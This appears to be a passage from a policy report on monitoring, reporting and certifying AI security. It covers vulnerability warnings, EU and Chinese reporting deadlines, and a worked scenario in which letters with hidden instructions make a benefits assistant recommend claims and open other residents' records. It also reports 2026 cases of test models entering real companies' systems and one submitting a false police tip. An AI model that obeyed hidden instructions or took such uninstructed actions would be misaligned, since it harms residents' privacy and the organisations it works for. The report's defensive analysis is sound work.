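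The successive notices probably helped people more than they confused them. All four recommended limiting access from the internet, and the later ones added details missing from the first. Repetition was also useful because new users were arriving every week. None of the three bodies told people to remove software that another had told them to update.

But a user who read everything had four overlapping lists and no indication of what to do first. News summaries could also make the advice less clear. CNCERT advised users to update the agent promptly but to switch off automatic updates for plugins, because an attacker could tamper with an update. CGTN's summary shortened the second point to "disable automatic updates", which a hurried reader could have applied to the agent itself. One official page with dated additions would have avoided this. The free tokens were a more confusing signal than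 any difference between the notices.

Nearly nine in ten of the exposed installations were outside China, where these bodies could not contact the owners directly. Thailand's incident response team, ThaiCERT, relayed CNCERT's warning on 16 March, six days after it was issued. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) cites a news site, The Hacker News, as its source and gives no figure for Thailand. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority warned organisations to keep OpenClaw away from sensitive systems, according to the OECD's *Security Incidents and Warnings Over OpenClaw AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a machine-written summary.

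Relaying a warning takes few resources and little expertise. But if the Chinese centre had sent ThaiCERT a list of exposed addresses in Thailand directly, ThaiCERT could have contacted the owners instead of hoping they read its website.

### The first 20 hours after the Langflow disclosure

Langflow users can publish an AI workflow that anyone can run without logging in. The server should have run only the workflow its owner had stored, but it also accepted workflows sent by visitors and ran any code in them without restrictions. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore take control of it.

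The flaw became public on 17 March 2026. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig recorded attacks on its honeypots the next day:

| Time after disclosure | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 20 hours | First attempt to exploit the flaw |
| Just under 25 hours | First theft of sensitive data |
| 8 days | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue |
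| 22 days | Deadline for federal civilian agencies to act |

The last two dates come from GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database that includes CISA's catalogue. An administrator who waited for CISA's entry would have been exposed to attack for about a week. If the maker had announced the flaw at 5 p.m. on that Tuesday, the first attempt would have come by 1 p.m. on Wednesday, before many IT departments had discussed installing the update.

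Agencies can save some of this time if the maker tells them about the flaw before disclosing it publicly, so that they have a warning ready to send. However, each additional person who knows increases the risk of a leak. Agencies can also collect emergency contacts in advance. A small office that cannot react overnight is better protected by keeping such tools off the public internet from the start.

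Users who act on a warning may not stay protected for long. In August CISA reported attacks on another Langflow flaw, which affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). Anyone who had installed 1.9.0 in March and not updated since was vulnerable again.

### Measuring whether monitoring works

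An agency's monitoring can be judged by how quickly it issues warnings, what share of affected users receive them, and what share of those recipients act on them. Counting published alerts is easier but not very informative, since an agency can publish many that nobody reads.

An agency's time to warning depends on when it starts counting. An agency that warns people within a day of the first report looks fast, but if the attacks began six weeks before that report, its monitoring has a serious gap. The agency should record the time to warning from both the first attack and the first report, and correct the date of the first attack when investigators find an earlier one.

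To calculate the share of users a warning reached, the agency needs an estimate of the total number of users. It can estimate this by scanning for exposed software and, for the rest, by using vendors' customer lists or bills of materials. Page views are a poor measure of how many users a warning reached. ThaiCERT's OpenClaw notice has shown 392 views, but some of those readers may not use OpenClaw, and some users may have read the warning elsewhere.

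Repeating the scan shows how many owners have closed an exposed port or installed a patch. For changes that outsiders can't observe, such as tighter permissions, the agency has to ask users and check a sample of the answers. If few owners have made the fix, some may have lacked the staff to do it rather than ignored the warning. Many American local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), and federal support for their information-sharing centre has changed. These offices may need somebody else to install the patch.

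### Why prompt injection fits badly into vulnerability databases

The Langflow record works because it describes one mistake in one product, and one update removes it. Prompt injection is a weakness of language models in general, so a record would have to cover every version of nearly every product that contains a language model, and there would be no patched version to recommend. Recording each successful attack sentence separately would not help either, because attackers can reword a sentence faster than anyone can issue record numbers.

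Severity is also hard to state. Databases usually give a flaw a single severity score, but the danger of a hidden instruction depends on the permissions each office has granted the AI system.

Some cases do fit, such as EchoLeak, an attack in which an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak internal data. Microsoft published a CVE number for it in June 2025 and fixed it on its own servers. The record covered a specific route by which data could escape, which Microsoft could close even though the model could still confuse instructions with data. The link previews that PromptArmor exploited are a similar route. Agencies can therefore ask researchers to report what an injection made possible, as well as the words that triggered it.

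MITRE has also added prompts built from untrusted input to CWE, its catalogue of common types of weakness. The entry gives researchers a shared name for the problem but doesn't identify the affected products. CISA still doesn't list the general weakness in its catalogue of exploited flaws because it requires a clear remedy, so prompt injection might never appear there even if attackers used it every day.

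*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and have legal protection for good-faith testing. A coordination centre would pass reports to every developer whose model might share the flaw, since an attack that works on one language model often works on others.

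A useful record for the benefits assistant might state that a malicious letter succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts against version 3.2. It would also list the permissions the assistant had and the safeguards that lowered the success rate. Instead of naming a version that fixes the weakness, it would give a date for the next test.

The main difficulty is deciding when to publish. With ordinary software, researchers can wait for the patch, which protects users who install it even if attackers then read the details. Prompt injection has no patch that gives this protection. A full public record would give attackers a working letter, but a vague one would not help other vendors test their products. The centre could give vendors the full text and publish only the method and the safeguards. Vendors might then train their models to refuse that particular letter and report the problem as solved, so the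 next test should also include new wordings.

### An attack on the benefits assistant

Suppose 40 town halls now use the benefits assistant. On 1 June, applicants at six of them begin submitting letters from the same invented landlord. Each letter contains a hidden instruction to recommend the claim. Several parties have part of the evidence:

| Source | What it could reveal | What would be missing |
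|---|---|---|
| CVE list and CISA's catalogue | Known flaws in the surrounding software | The attack, which uses no coding mistake |
| Internet scan | Addresses of the upload pages | The letters, which arrive as normal uploads |
| AI bill of materials | Which products use the same language model | Each town hall's permissions |
| One town hall's files | The letters and decisions there | Similar letters elsewhere |
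| Vendor's logs | The same landlord at six town halls, if the vendor compares them | Whether the landlord exists |
| Model developer's records | Repeated instructions in the text sent to the model | The caseworkers' decisions |

The agency can get the first two without anyone's help, and neither reveals the attack. If the attackers had exploited a known flaw in the upload page instead, the agency might have found the vulnerable pages with a scan and counted how many the town halls fixed.

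On 9 June a caseworker notices hidden text in a letter and tells the vendor. The vendor searches its logs for the landlord's name, finds the other five town halls and informs the agency on 11 June. The agency sends a warning the next day, 11 days after the first letter. Ten of those days passed before the agency was informed, and the vendor could shorten that period by having its software flag any new landlord who appears at several town halls within a few days.

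In its warning, the agency describes how the attackers hid the text but leaves out the exact wording. It asks town halls to hold any claim whose letter contains hidden text until a second caseworker has read it. The agency reaches 30 of the 40 town halls, or 75%. Of those 30, 18 confirm that they have checked their recent claims, which is 60% of the town halls reached but only 45% of all 40.

The agency can now work out where more effort would help. Reaching all 40 town halls would protect 24 if the same 60% acted, while persuading 90% of the 30 it already reached would protect 27. It starts by telephoning the 12 that received the warning and did not respond. The ten it missed were not on the vendor's customer list because they had bought the assistant through a reseller, so the agency asks the reseller for their contacts the same afternoon.

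## Taking reports and responding to incidents

When someone reports an attack on an AI system, or an AI agent that did something nobody asked for, responders follow the same basic steps as in any computer incident. They decide whether to take the case, judge how serious it is, limit the damage, preserve evidence, warn others, restore the service and publish what they learned. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, sets out NIST's general advice on incident response. American and Japanese agencies have since extended that advice to AI.

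Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 7 February 2028 a caseworker opens one of the benefits assistant's recommendations and finds another applicant's diagnosis in it. The assistant may have obeyed a hidden instruction in a letter or opened the wrong record. The fine-tuned model may have repeated an old case file. Or the assistant may have worked correctly, and a colleague had misfiled a doctor's note. The town hall has to act before it knows which of these happened.

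### Deciding what counts as an incident

US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, or that violates security policies. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, so it can cover an AI agent that changes someone else's records on its own initiative.

*AI Incident Management*, a NIST workshop presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed two categories of AI incidents. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and model theft, and the second covers harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. The second category includes both a state's hacking campaign and a chatbot's invented facts. Those cases need very different responders, so an agency would have to divide the category further.

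*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the October 2026 guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, introduces the term "SI control incident" for an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

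Under this definition, the leaked diagnosis could be a control incident if the assistant made a mistake, but not if someone tricked it with a letter. On Monday morning, nobody knows which happened. The agencies' descriptions also differ. Their guidance includes actions that affect nobody outside the organisation, whereas the NSA's announcement describes actions "with real-world impacts". A developer that read only the announcement might not count an incident in which an agent broke its limits but did no damage outside the company.

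The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines AI incidents more broadly, covering unexpected behaviour that violates ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk tolerance of society or an organisation. Two town halls with different risk tolerances could therefore disagree about whether the same event is an incident. The institute adds that an AI incident often looks like an ordinary cybersecurity incident until analysis reveals its connection with AI.

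At the other extreme, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) covers failures of human oversight that could be catastrophic. That threshold is useful for planning for national emergencies but far too high for an incident desk.

The reporting desk can define reportable events more easily by their effect than by their cause. It could accept any case in which an AI system read, changed or sent something without permission. Staff can then fill in the cause later, and an attack that first looks like a malfunction is still reportable.

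### Taking the report

Investigators can often date an ordinary intrusion from the first suspicious login. An attack on the benefits assistant may not leave one, because the letter arrives through the normal upload page and the assistant uses its own account, so the logs appear to show routine work.

The report form should therefore ask when the suspicious letter arrived, when the assistant first did something wrong, when somebody noticed and when the vendor found out. The person reporting can leave any of these times blank and correct them later. The form should also ask for the versions of the model and the system prompt, the assistant's permissions, and whether the assistant is still running. It should not ask for the full prompts at this stage, because they may contain payslips and medical notes.

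The victim may not be the organisation that uses the AI system. If another company's agent altered the town hall's website, the town hall would need to know whom to contact at that company. The American guidance recommends that developers set up channels for reports from affected outsiders. SANS, an American security training organisation, asks potential victims whether their plans cover whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems.

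### Reporting deadlines in Europe and China

European and Chinese laws set fixed deadlines for different reporters and events.

| Rule | Who reports, and what | First report | Next report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (CRA): flaws | Maker: a flaw in its product that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
| CRA: incidents | Maker: a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report |
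| NIS2 | Covered organisation: a significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | One month after the 72-hour report |
| AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system: a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | As needed | No fixed date |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisation responsible for the data: a breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours | As facts emerge | No fixed date |
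| China: critical infrastructure | Operator: an incident rated "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour | As facts emerge | 30 days after the response ends |
| China: central government bodies | The body concerned: the same | 2 hours | As facts emerge | 30 days after the response ends |
| China: other network operators | Operator: the same | 4 hours | As facts emerge | 30 days after the response ends |

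The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, more than a year before its main security requirements take effect, and they cover products already on sale. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) explains that a maker normally has to report a flaw only when it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it.

Mayoral-Vilches expects this trigger to work badly as attackers automate their work. If AI tools constantly probe every exposed product, evidence of exploitation will be either everywhere or too faint to detect. Data he cites on 3,549 pairs of flaws and exploits show the median time to exploitation falling from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. A warning after 24 hours would come too late for the first victims, although it could still help users the attackers had not yet reached. He writes for Alias Robotics, a company that develops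 the kind of automated defence he recommends.

Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Those that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

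China's deadlines come from national rules that took effect in November 2025. One threshold for a "relatively major" incident is a leak of at least a million people's data, so most failures of a local benefits system would not qualify on that basis. Authorities may treat an operator more leniently if it had taken reasonable precautions and reported promptly. An operator that has to report within an hour can say little more than that something is wrong and what it has switched off. For an AI incident, the first report should allow "unknown" as the cause, because an early guess could send other organisations looking for the wrong problem.

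### The deadlines for the benefits assistant

The town hall in this example runs the vendor's software on its own servers and is in an EU country that applies NIS2 to local government. It becomes aware of the incident at 09:00. At 09:30 it calls the vendor and switches off the assistant's record lookups.

At 15:00 the vendor finds a letter in the logs that contains a hidden instruction. The assistant opened 60 other residents' records after reading it. The vendor now has reliable evidence that somebody exploited a flaw in its product, so its deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act run from 15:00, six hours after the caseworker's discovery.

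| Deadline in 2028 | Who reports to whom | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 February, immediately | Town hall to the vendor, then to the market surveillance authority | AI Act |
| Tuesday 8 February, 09:00 | Town hall to the national incident response team (CSIRT): early warning | NIS2 |
| Tuesday 8 February, 15:00 | Vendor to its coordinating CSIRT and ENISA: early warning | CRA |
| Thursday 10 February, 09:00 | Town hall to the CSIRT: fuller report | NIS2 |
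| Thursday 10 February, 09:00 | Town hall to the data protection authority | GDPR |
| Thursday 10 February, 15:00 | Vendor to the coordinating CSIRT and ENISA: fuller report | CRA |
| Tuesday 22 February | Vendor to the market surveillance authority | AI Act |
| Monday 28 February | Vendor to the coordinating CSIRT and ENISA: final report, if it releases an update on 14 February | CRA |
| Friday 10 March | Town hall to the CSIRT: final report, if it sent the fuller one on 10 February | NIS2 |

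The two AI Act entries assume that the exposure of 60 people's files breaches their fundamental rights seriously enough to require a report. Even without them, the two organisations have to file seven reports. The vendor can send each of its Cyber Resilience Act reports to both recipients through one platform, but no such platform yet covers all four laws. If the vendor's main office is in another country, its coordinating CSIRT will also differ from the town hall's. In the United Kingdom, the fixed deadline most likely to apply to this town hall is 72 hours, for a report to the Information Commissioner's Office.

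*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model's provider and the system's provider have separate duties. The developer of the language model may therefore have nothing to report here, although it holds records that the vendor needs. The paper advises companies to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory would also help the town hall find out on Monday which laws apply.

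### Judging severity and limiting the damage

Responders should grade an AI incident by what the system could have reached as well as the harm already found. At 09:15 the town hall knows of one exposed diagnosis, but the assistant's database account can open the files of 20,000 residents. The town hall therefore treats all 20,000 as possibly exposed until it can use the logs to narrow the number to 60. The incident is still serious even then, because anyone can copy the letter and 40 town halls use the same product.

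The next decision is how much to switch off. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate without stopping the service, and what doing nothing would cost. For the benefits assistant, the choices might look like this:

| Measure | What it would stop | What it would leave or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold letters from the same sender | More letters under that name | The same instruction under another name |
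| Return to the previous version | A fault introduced by the latest update | Weaknesses that both versions share |
| Switch off record lookups | Access to other residents' files | Caseworkers have to look up records themselves |
| Switch off the assistant | All further actions by the assistant | Applicants wait longer for a decision |

The town hall switched off the lookups because this protected the files whatever the cause. It could do this without waiting for the vendor, but only the developer could restore an older language model. The contract should therefore include an emergency contact at the vendor, and the vendor should have one at the developer.

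Responders may also depend on an AI supplier during the investigation. SANS asks whether a team could switch to computing capacity it controls if its model provider refused to process evidence. A hosted model might flag a malicious file as attempted misuse, even when the victim submitted it.

### Preserving evidence and finding the cause

Before the vendor repairs anything, it should save the letter's original file, the text the assistant extracted from it, the system prompt, the model version, the permission list and a record of every tool call. Under the AI Act, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The vendor should also ask the developer to keep the same model version available, since a replacement may respond differently to the letter.

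These records contain personal data. If the vendor deleted them to protect applicants, it would destroy the evidence. Sending everything to the CSIRT would let more people see the applicants' medical notes. It is better to keep one sealed copy with a hash, a short list of people who may open it and a deletion date, and to give outsiders a version without names. Software that removes names may overlook or delete hidden text, so investigators still need the original.

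Investigators get better evidence of why the assistant opened the records by repeating the event on an isolated copy of it, with invented records, than by asking it. A language model produces its explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may have little to do with the actual cause.

The vendor submits the letter 20 times, and the copy opens other residents' records in 17 attempts. The vendor then removes the hidden instruction and submits the letter another 20 times, and the copy never opens other residents' records. The true rate without the instruction could still be as high as about 14%, but that is far below the 85% observed with it, so the hidden instruction almost certainly caused the behaviour.

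A rare fault would be harder to reproduce. If the assistant made a certain mistake in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no mistake in 20 runs would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The vendor would need 59 runs to bring the chance of seeing no mistake below 5%. An investigator who repeats an event a few times without seeing a mistake therefore cannot rule out a fault in the AI system.

The assistant tried to open the records because of the hidden instruction. It succeeded because the vendor's lookup tool accepted file numbers taken from the letter, and because the town hall had widened the database account's access in January so that the assistant could handle joint applications from couples. Under the American definition, this was an attack rather than a control incident, but the repair, limiting the tool and the account, is the same as it would have been after a mistake.

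Without good records, an AI incident can end in a dispute between suppliers. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical company whose planning agent reads a hidden instruction in an external report and ships goods without authorisation. The model's developer says its model is working normally, the provider blames an unexpected command, and the company never learns the cause.

### Warning others, recovering and publishing lessons

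The vendor has to tell the other 39 town halls what to switch off and how to search their logs. The model's developer needs the full letter, because the same instruction may work on other customers' products. The 60 residents need to know which of their details the assistant exposed, and the GDPR requires the town hall to tell them without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Public warnings from the national agency come later.

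The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on best practices for service providers when communicating under pressure* (2026) argues that good communication during an outage limits disruption and preserves a provider's credibility. A provider can send a useful first message before it knows the cause, as long as it separates what it has confirmed from what it suspects.

Restoring a backup is often the main step in recovering from an ordinary attack, but it would not fix the benefits assistant, because the backup has the same weakness. The town hall therefore restores the service in stages. The assistant first runs without lookups, which return once the laboratory has tested the repaired tool and the narrower account with new versions of the letter. Caseworkers also review every claim the assistant handled between the letter's arrival and Monday morning, because switching off the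 lookups did not correct any wrong decisions already made.

Afterwards, the vendor should publish the sequence of events, the causes and the repairs, but not the wording of the letter. The times recorded on the report form are especially useful because other vendors can see whether detection, communication or repair took longest, and check the same interval in their own plans.

### The American and Japanese guidance

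The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although companies that use such agents may apply them too. The table groups the practices that deal with incident response.

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Readiness | Write down the intended response to defined scenarios, hold drills and open a channel for outsiders' reports |
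| Triage | Agree on warning signs, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses |
| Evidence | Collect, retain and analyse it |
| Executive decisions | Have senior leaders take part in decisions to pause or restart work, after learning the risks |
| Recovery | Verify and strengthen the safeguards before agents resume work |
| Reporting | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly |
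| Outside audit | Work with independent external auditors and evaluators |

Senior leaders' approval matters most for a restart, because a team with a deadline might otherwise restart its own project too early. Involving them can slow down an urgent shutdown, so staff on duty should be able to stop an agent without permission. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so two developers may still grade the same event differently.

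The advice on outside auditors comes amid a dispute over which ones AI companies should use. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and want the companies to use established incident response firms as well. Those firms know how to investigate a break-in but may have less experience of working out why a model behaves as it does, so a large incident would probably need both kinds of organisation.

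Japan's paper is broader and more abstract. The Japan AI Safety Institute published it in January 2026 for organisations that use AI in their operations. It assesses a system by observability, which is how well people can see what the AI does and why, and controllability, which is how precisely they can stop or limit it. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) combines the two:

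| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Responders can find the faulty part and isolate it | Responders can see the problem but can't stop it |
| Unobservable | Responders can stop the system but not find the cause, so they may switch off too much | Responders can do neither; the most dangerous state |

The benefits assistant was observable because the vendor had kept its logs, and controllable because the town hall could switch off the lookup tool separately. Without that option, the town hall would have had to stop the whole assistant.

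The Japanese paper proposes that AI take over much of the response. In one of its scenarios, an AI traces an error to mislabelled training data and restores the model before any person intervenes. That would save time, but the scenarios are invented and do not test whether such a responder works. A responder built on a language model could also read the same hidden instruction as the system it investigates. Johnson reports that the American guidance warns against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain other AI. The American paper is more useful for writing a response plan. The Japanese summary edition states that it is not a list of best practices.

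Few organisations have updated their incident response plans for AI, according to *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026), a lawyer's opinion article. Developers' safety policies may not fill the gap. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) compares these policies with China's four-phase framework for emergencies and finds that their core matches the prevention and monitoring phases. The phases after an emergency begins get less attention.

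The American work is continuing. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants. NIST plans to update its general incident response guidelines and wants to clarify what developers, deployers and users each have to do.

### How companies reported the summer 2026 cases

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models under test had entered real organisations' systems. The dates on which some of these cases became public are known:

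| Company | Public disclosure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was public by 23 July |
| Anthropic | Four incidents disclosed between 30 July and 9 September |
| Meta | Confirmed in August that its model had entered another company's systems |
| Google | Confirmed in September that its model had entered three companies' systems |

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) gives the date for OpenAI, and *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) names Hugging Face as the victim. Publication dates alone are a poor measure of a company's response. A company might tell the victim within an hour and publish its findings weeks later, or publish soon after discovering a break-in that happened months before. To compare the cases, an agency would need to know when the model entered the system,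 who noticed, and when the company told the victim and the government.

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to look into it or contact anyone. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

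Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The low impact in Philadelphia was partly luck, because a more credible-looking tip could have taken up detectives' time. The police still had a fair complaint, since they could not judge the tip properly without knowing where it came from.

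The two months cover both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it then took to inform the police. If nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic noticed, better monitoring would have helped most. If Anthropic knew early, the fault lay in its reporting. A law that requires a report within 24 hours of discovery would shorten only the second period.

Late detection may be common. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models under test because of the volume of data. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar cases could have occurred over the summer. The companies could test this guess by searching their old logs.

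### Arguments about a compulsory duty to report

One reason to require developers to report incidents is that a company may not know that an AI agent has broken into its system, and the agent's developer may lose customers by disclosing it. Under voluntary guidance, the most careful developer can look the least safe because it searches its logs and publishes what it finds. Requiring all developers to report would reduce that disadvantage and give agencies comparable figures.

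One argument against mandatory reporting is that legal consequences can change how people respond to an incident. Engineers may spend the first day filling in forms with lawyers instead of containing the incident. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that members at a Senate hearing on 30 September asked how the law could hold developers liable for harm from rogue agents. A developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason to report as little as the law allows. Broad rules can also flood an agency with minor cases that nobody has time to read.

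NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous, multidirectional exchange of safety knowledge from formal notification of the government. A duty to notify could damage that exchange if companies began to treat every informal warning as a legal filing. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) proposes tying each reporting requirement to a public policy purpose, which would be a good test for AI requirements too. A report meant to help victims has to be fast but can be short, while one meant for national statistics can wait a month.

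A narrow reporting duty would probably do the most good for the least paperwork. A developer that learns its agent has entered or altered someone else's system without permission could be required to tell the owner within 24 hours and a government body within 72. Reporting near-misses could stay voluntary, with legal protection for those who do it. The law would also have to require developers to keep and review their logs, since they could otherwise avoid the deadlines by not checking for incidents.

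### Proposals for a federal investigation body

When developers are required to report incidents, the government learns that something happened but relies on the developer to explain why. Two proposals in Congress would have outsiders investigate the causes. One, a bill from Senator Ed Markey, would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

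A bipartisan bill from November would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers have also proposed safeguards for the federal government's AI agents.

Another bill from the same months would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia), and a third would set security standards for agents (Sabin). Restricting a model or setting standards would not show what went wrong in a particular case.

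The US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022. The board examined the 2023 theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's servers and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. But the board could not compel anyone to testify, and some of its members worked for companies in the industry it examined. The department dismissed the members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

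Supporters of a new body to investigate AI incidents can cite the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents but does not punish airlines. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The board publishes the facts, with a few exceptions such as cockpit recordings. A similar board for AI could compare cases across developers, which no developer can do with only its own logs.

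The comparison has limits. A crash is hard to miss, while an agent's intrusion can go unnoticed for months, so an AI board would depend on reports that companies don't yet have to make. It might also face hundreds of cases, need experts who can earn far more working for developers, and interfere with criminal investigations. If the board's own reports were too detailed, they could also help attackers.

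A board could manage these problems if it took only a few serious cases a year, had the power to demand logs, and had a deadline for its public reports. It should be separate from CAISI, which also promotes American AI, and its members should not work for the companies they investigate. Congress would have to protect the board's members from dismissal mid-case. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their supporters will probably have to reintroduce them.

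## Keeping a certificate valid as systems and attacks change

A certificate describes one version of a system on the dates it was tested. In January 2028, the town hall gave the benefits assistant's database account wider access, so the finding that the database blocked all 80 forbidden actions no longer applied. Nobody repeated the test, and the attack in February exploited the wider access.

A certificate can become outdated when the vendor edits the prompt or the model developer replaces the language model. New attack methods also make it outdated, even if the product stays the same, because they make the old tests too easy.

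### Which changes need a new test

The vendor and the certification body can sort changes by asking which results on the certificate each one could alter.

| Change | New testing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in the manual | None | No result depends on it |
| Patch for the upload page | None for this certificate | The certificate excludes the page, which has its own test report |
| New layout for the caseworker's screen | Display check for all 200 pairs of letters | The new layout could hide text that the old one showed |
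| Wider database permissions | The 80 forbidden actions | The old result depended on the old limits |
| New text-recognition model | Hash, 500 payslips and 200 pairs | It determines what text the language model receives |
| Edited system prompt | 200 pairs and a free attack | One sentence can change how the model treats instructions in letters |
| Newly published attack method | A free attack that uses it | The old tests did not include it |
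| New language model | Full evaluation | Most of the results depend on how the model behaves |
| Permission to pay claims automatically | Full evaluation | The certificate assumes that a caseworker decides |

A partial retest should leave out whole tests rather than shorten each one. Suppose a prompt edit raises the true success rate of hidden instructions from 1.5% to 4.5%. The edited system would pass a full test of 200 pairs, with a limit of four changed recommendations, about one time in 20. It would pass a shortened test of 50 pairs, with a limit of one, about one time in three.

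### European rules on changes

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 has a subclause, at most about a page long, on "Life cycle triggers" for testing. CEN-CENELEC also counts system prompts as part of a system's configuration, so a vendor can't edit the prompt and claim that the configuration is unchanged. A companion draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, has a heading for events that may indicate a substantial modification, so logs could help show when a system needs a new assessment.

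Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in a hiring tool with a newer one. Whether this counts as substantial depends on whether the vendor planned for it in the first assessment, which gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. The vendor of the benefits assistant assesses its own product, so it would both write the plan and judge whether a new model fits it.

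A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on its duties. That could happen to the town hall if it let the assistant pay claims. Schnurr also describes a hospital where an update to one system changes the risk scores it sends to another. The second system may then give worse warnings even though nobody has changed it, and neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

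The Commission has to write guidelines on the subject, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, and the AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026. Schnurr proposes lists of changes that do and don't count, like those in EU guidance on medical software. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. These companies would benefit from fewer reassessments, but clear lists would also help small vendors that can't afford a lawyer for every update.

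ETSI only recommends new tests after a major update, so a town hall that wants them should put them in the contract.

### How the EUCC keeps, suspends and withdraws certificates

The EUCC, the EU's scheme for products such as chips, has much more detailed rules. The European Commission set them out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) and an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025).

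| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Time passes | The certificate expires after five years at most, unless the national authority approves a longer period |
| Minor change, with no adverse effect on the certified assurance | The certification body keeps the certificate and adds a maintenance report |
| Major change, which may weaken that assurance | The laboratory re-evaluates the product and reuses results that still apply |
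| New threats to an unchanged product | On request, the same laboratory reassesses it; the certification body then confirms, renews or withdraws the certificate |
| Exploitable flaw with a remedy | The holder proposes a repair and the certification body reviews the certificate |
| Exploitable flaw without a remedy | The certification body withdraws the certificate |
| Product no longer meets the scheme's requirements | The holder has up to 30 days to propose a remedy, or faces suspension or withdrawal |

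A certificate holder may sell a product as certified only if it is "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory evaluated. When the product changes, the holder describes the effects, but the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. This is stricter than the AI Act's self-assessment. Several minor changes can add up to a major one, so a holder cannot pass off a rebuilt product as a series of minor changes. ENISA's *Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) give examples of minor and major changes.

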